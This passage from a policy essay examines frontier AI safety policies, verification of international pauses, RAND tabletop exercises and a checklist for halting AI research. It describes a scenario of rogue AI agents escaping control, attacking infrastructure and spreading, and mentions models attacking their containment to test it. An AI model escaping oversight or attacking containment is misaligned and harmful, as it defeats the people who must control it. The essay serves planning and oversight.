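METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that they commonly include conditions for halting a model's deployment. In an intelligence explosion, the danger comes from models that a company uses internally, so halting deployment would usually not address it. Some commitments also loosen under pressure. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without them. This exception may be realistic, but it means one careless company can weaken another's policy.

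OpenAI has suggested closing this gap by having companies adopt the same conditional limits. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves the first threshold unspecified, which is the kind of uncertainty that made cooperation collapse in the experiments.

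Agreements between rival states need verification, because whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's essay never mentions China, without which a global pause would be impossible.

Fist and colleagues propose shortening those decades by starting now. Under their plan, the US government and industry would form a consortium to develop verification equipment, test it on real hardware and offer prizes for better designs. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its help. Such monitoring would be useful even if negotiations failed, though a government relying on it alone might never be confident enough to slow down.

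### Rehearsing the day after

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let people practise a response. They are part of the series of 52 runs that Girven describes. In 2025, RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened.

The players, who needed no preparation, acted as senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

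The players had trouble with the first half because the best responses to the possible culprits conflicted. They wanted to prepare for an attack on Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. Only a few actions were safe without knowing which it was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

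By the second half, many doubted that any effective response was possible. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but the players believed that the government had little ability to do so and would depend on the companies that made them, some of them foreign. They also lacked:

- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system
- communications that the AI could not have compromised
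- backups for services such as finance, food and health care
- an established private channel to China about rogue AI

The players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

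Another scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to recursive self-improvement. China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for help. Girven reports that over six runs, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to check such technical claims and the ability to act faster.

Four groups in a row asked for a channel to China, so somebody should probably set one up. But exercises like these are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs, and 11 of those were in a single run. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The participants also didn't risk losing an election or a company by making the wrong choice.

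The exercises also can't measure response time, because the facilitator advances the clock by a week between the two halves, whether or not the players' orders could have taken effect by then. Measuring it requires a live drill, in which someone sends an unannounced alert and records when each step happens. A company could do this with its halt system every month. A government could at least test the early steps by checking how long a company's report takes to reach an official who has the power to respond.

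### A checklist for triggers

A trigger has a working response if people can answer five questions. The table applies them to OpenAI's automatic halt and to a hypothetical US government order to slow automated research.

| Requirement | Question | OpenAI's halt when a model gets online | A government slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | Who gives the order, and who replaces them if they are away? | Software stops the work and calls the security team | Unclear; Fist and colleagues want the White House to assign roles |
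| Legal authority | Could that person give the order today? | Yes, on the company's own computers | Doubtful; the June order restricted access, not research |
| Resources in place | Do the staff, money and equipment already exist? | Yes, at a high cost in computing power | Only in part; verification equipment is still at an early stage |
| A rehearsal | Has anyone tried the whole chain against the clock? | OpenAI's models constantly attack the containment, which tests only part of the chain | Only discussions of other crises |
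| A rule for standing down | What evidence ends the response, and who judges it? | After the September pause, a confirmed fix and further testing | None |

Planners are most likely to forget the last requirement, because it seems less urgent than the others. But if officials can't say how a slowdown would end, they will hesitate to start one, and companies will resist it more. When OpenAI announced its pause in September, it named its conditions for resuming, and it resumed work within days. The Commerce Department did not define the concerns behind its June order, so Anthropic had no obvious way to show it had dealt with them.

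The simplest rule is an expiry date. Limits could lapse after 90 days unless officials renewed them. This protects companies from temporary limits becoming permanent, but it would be dangerous in an intelligence explosion, because a deadlocked government might let the limits lapse when they were most needed. The opposite rule keeps research stopped until the company proves it is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A government could combine the two rules by letting limits on ordinary research expire and requiring evidence before the most dangerous work restarts.
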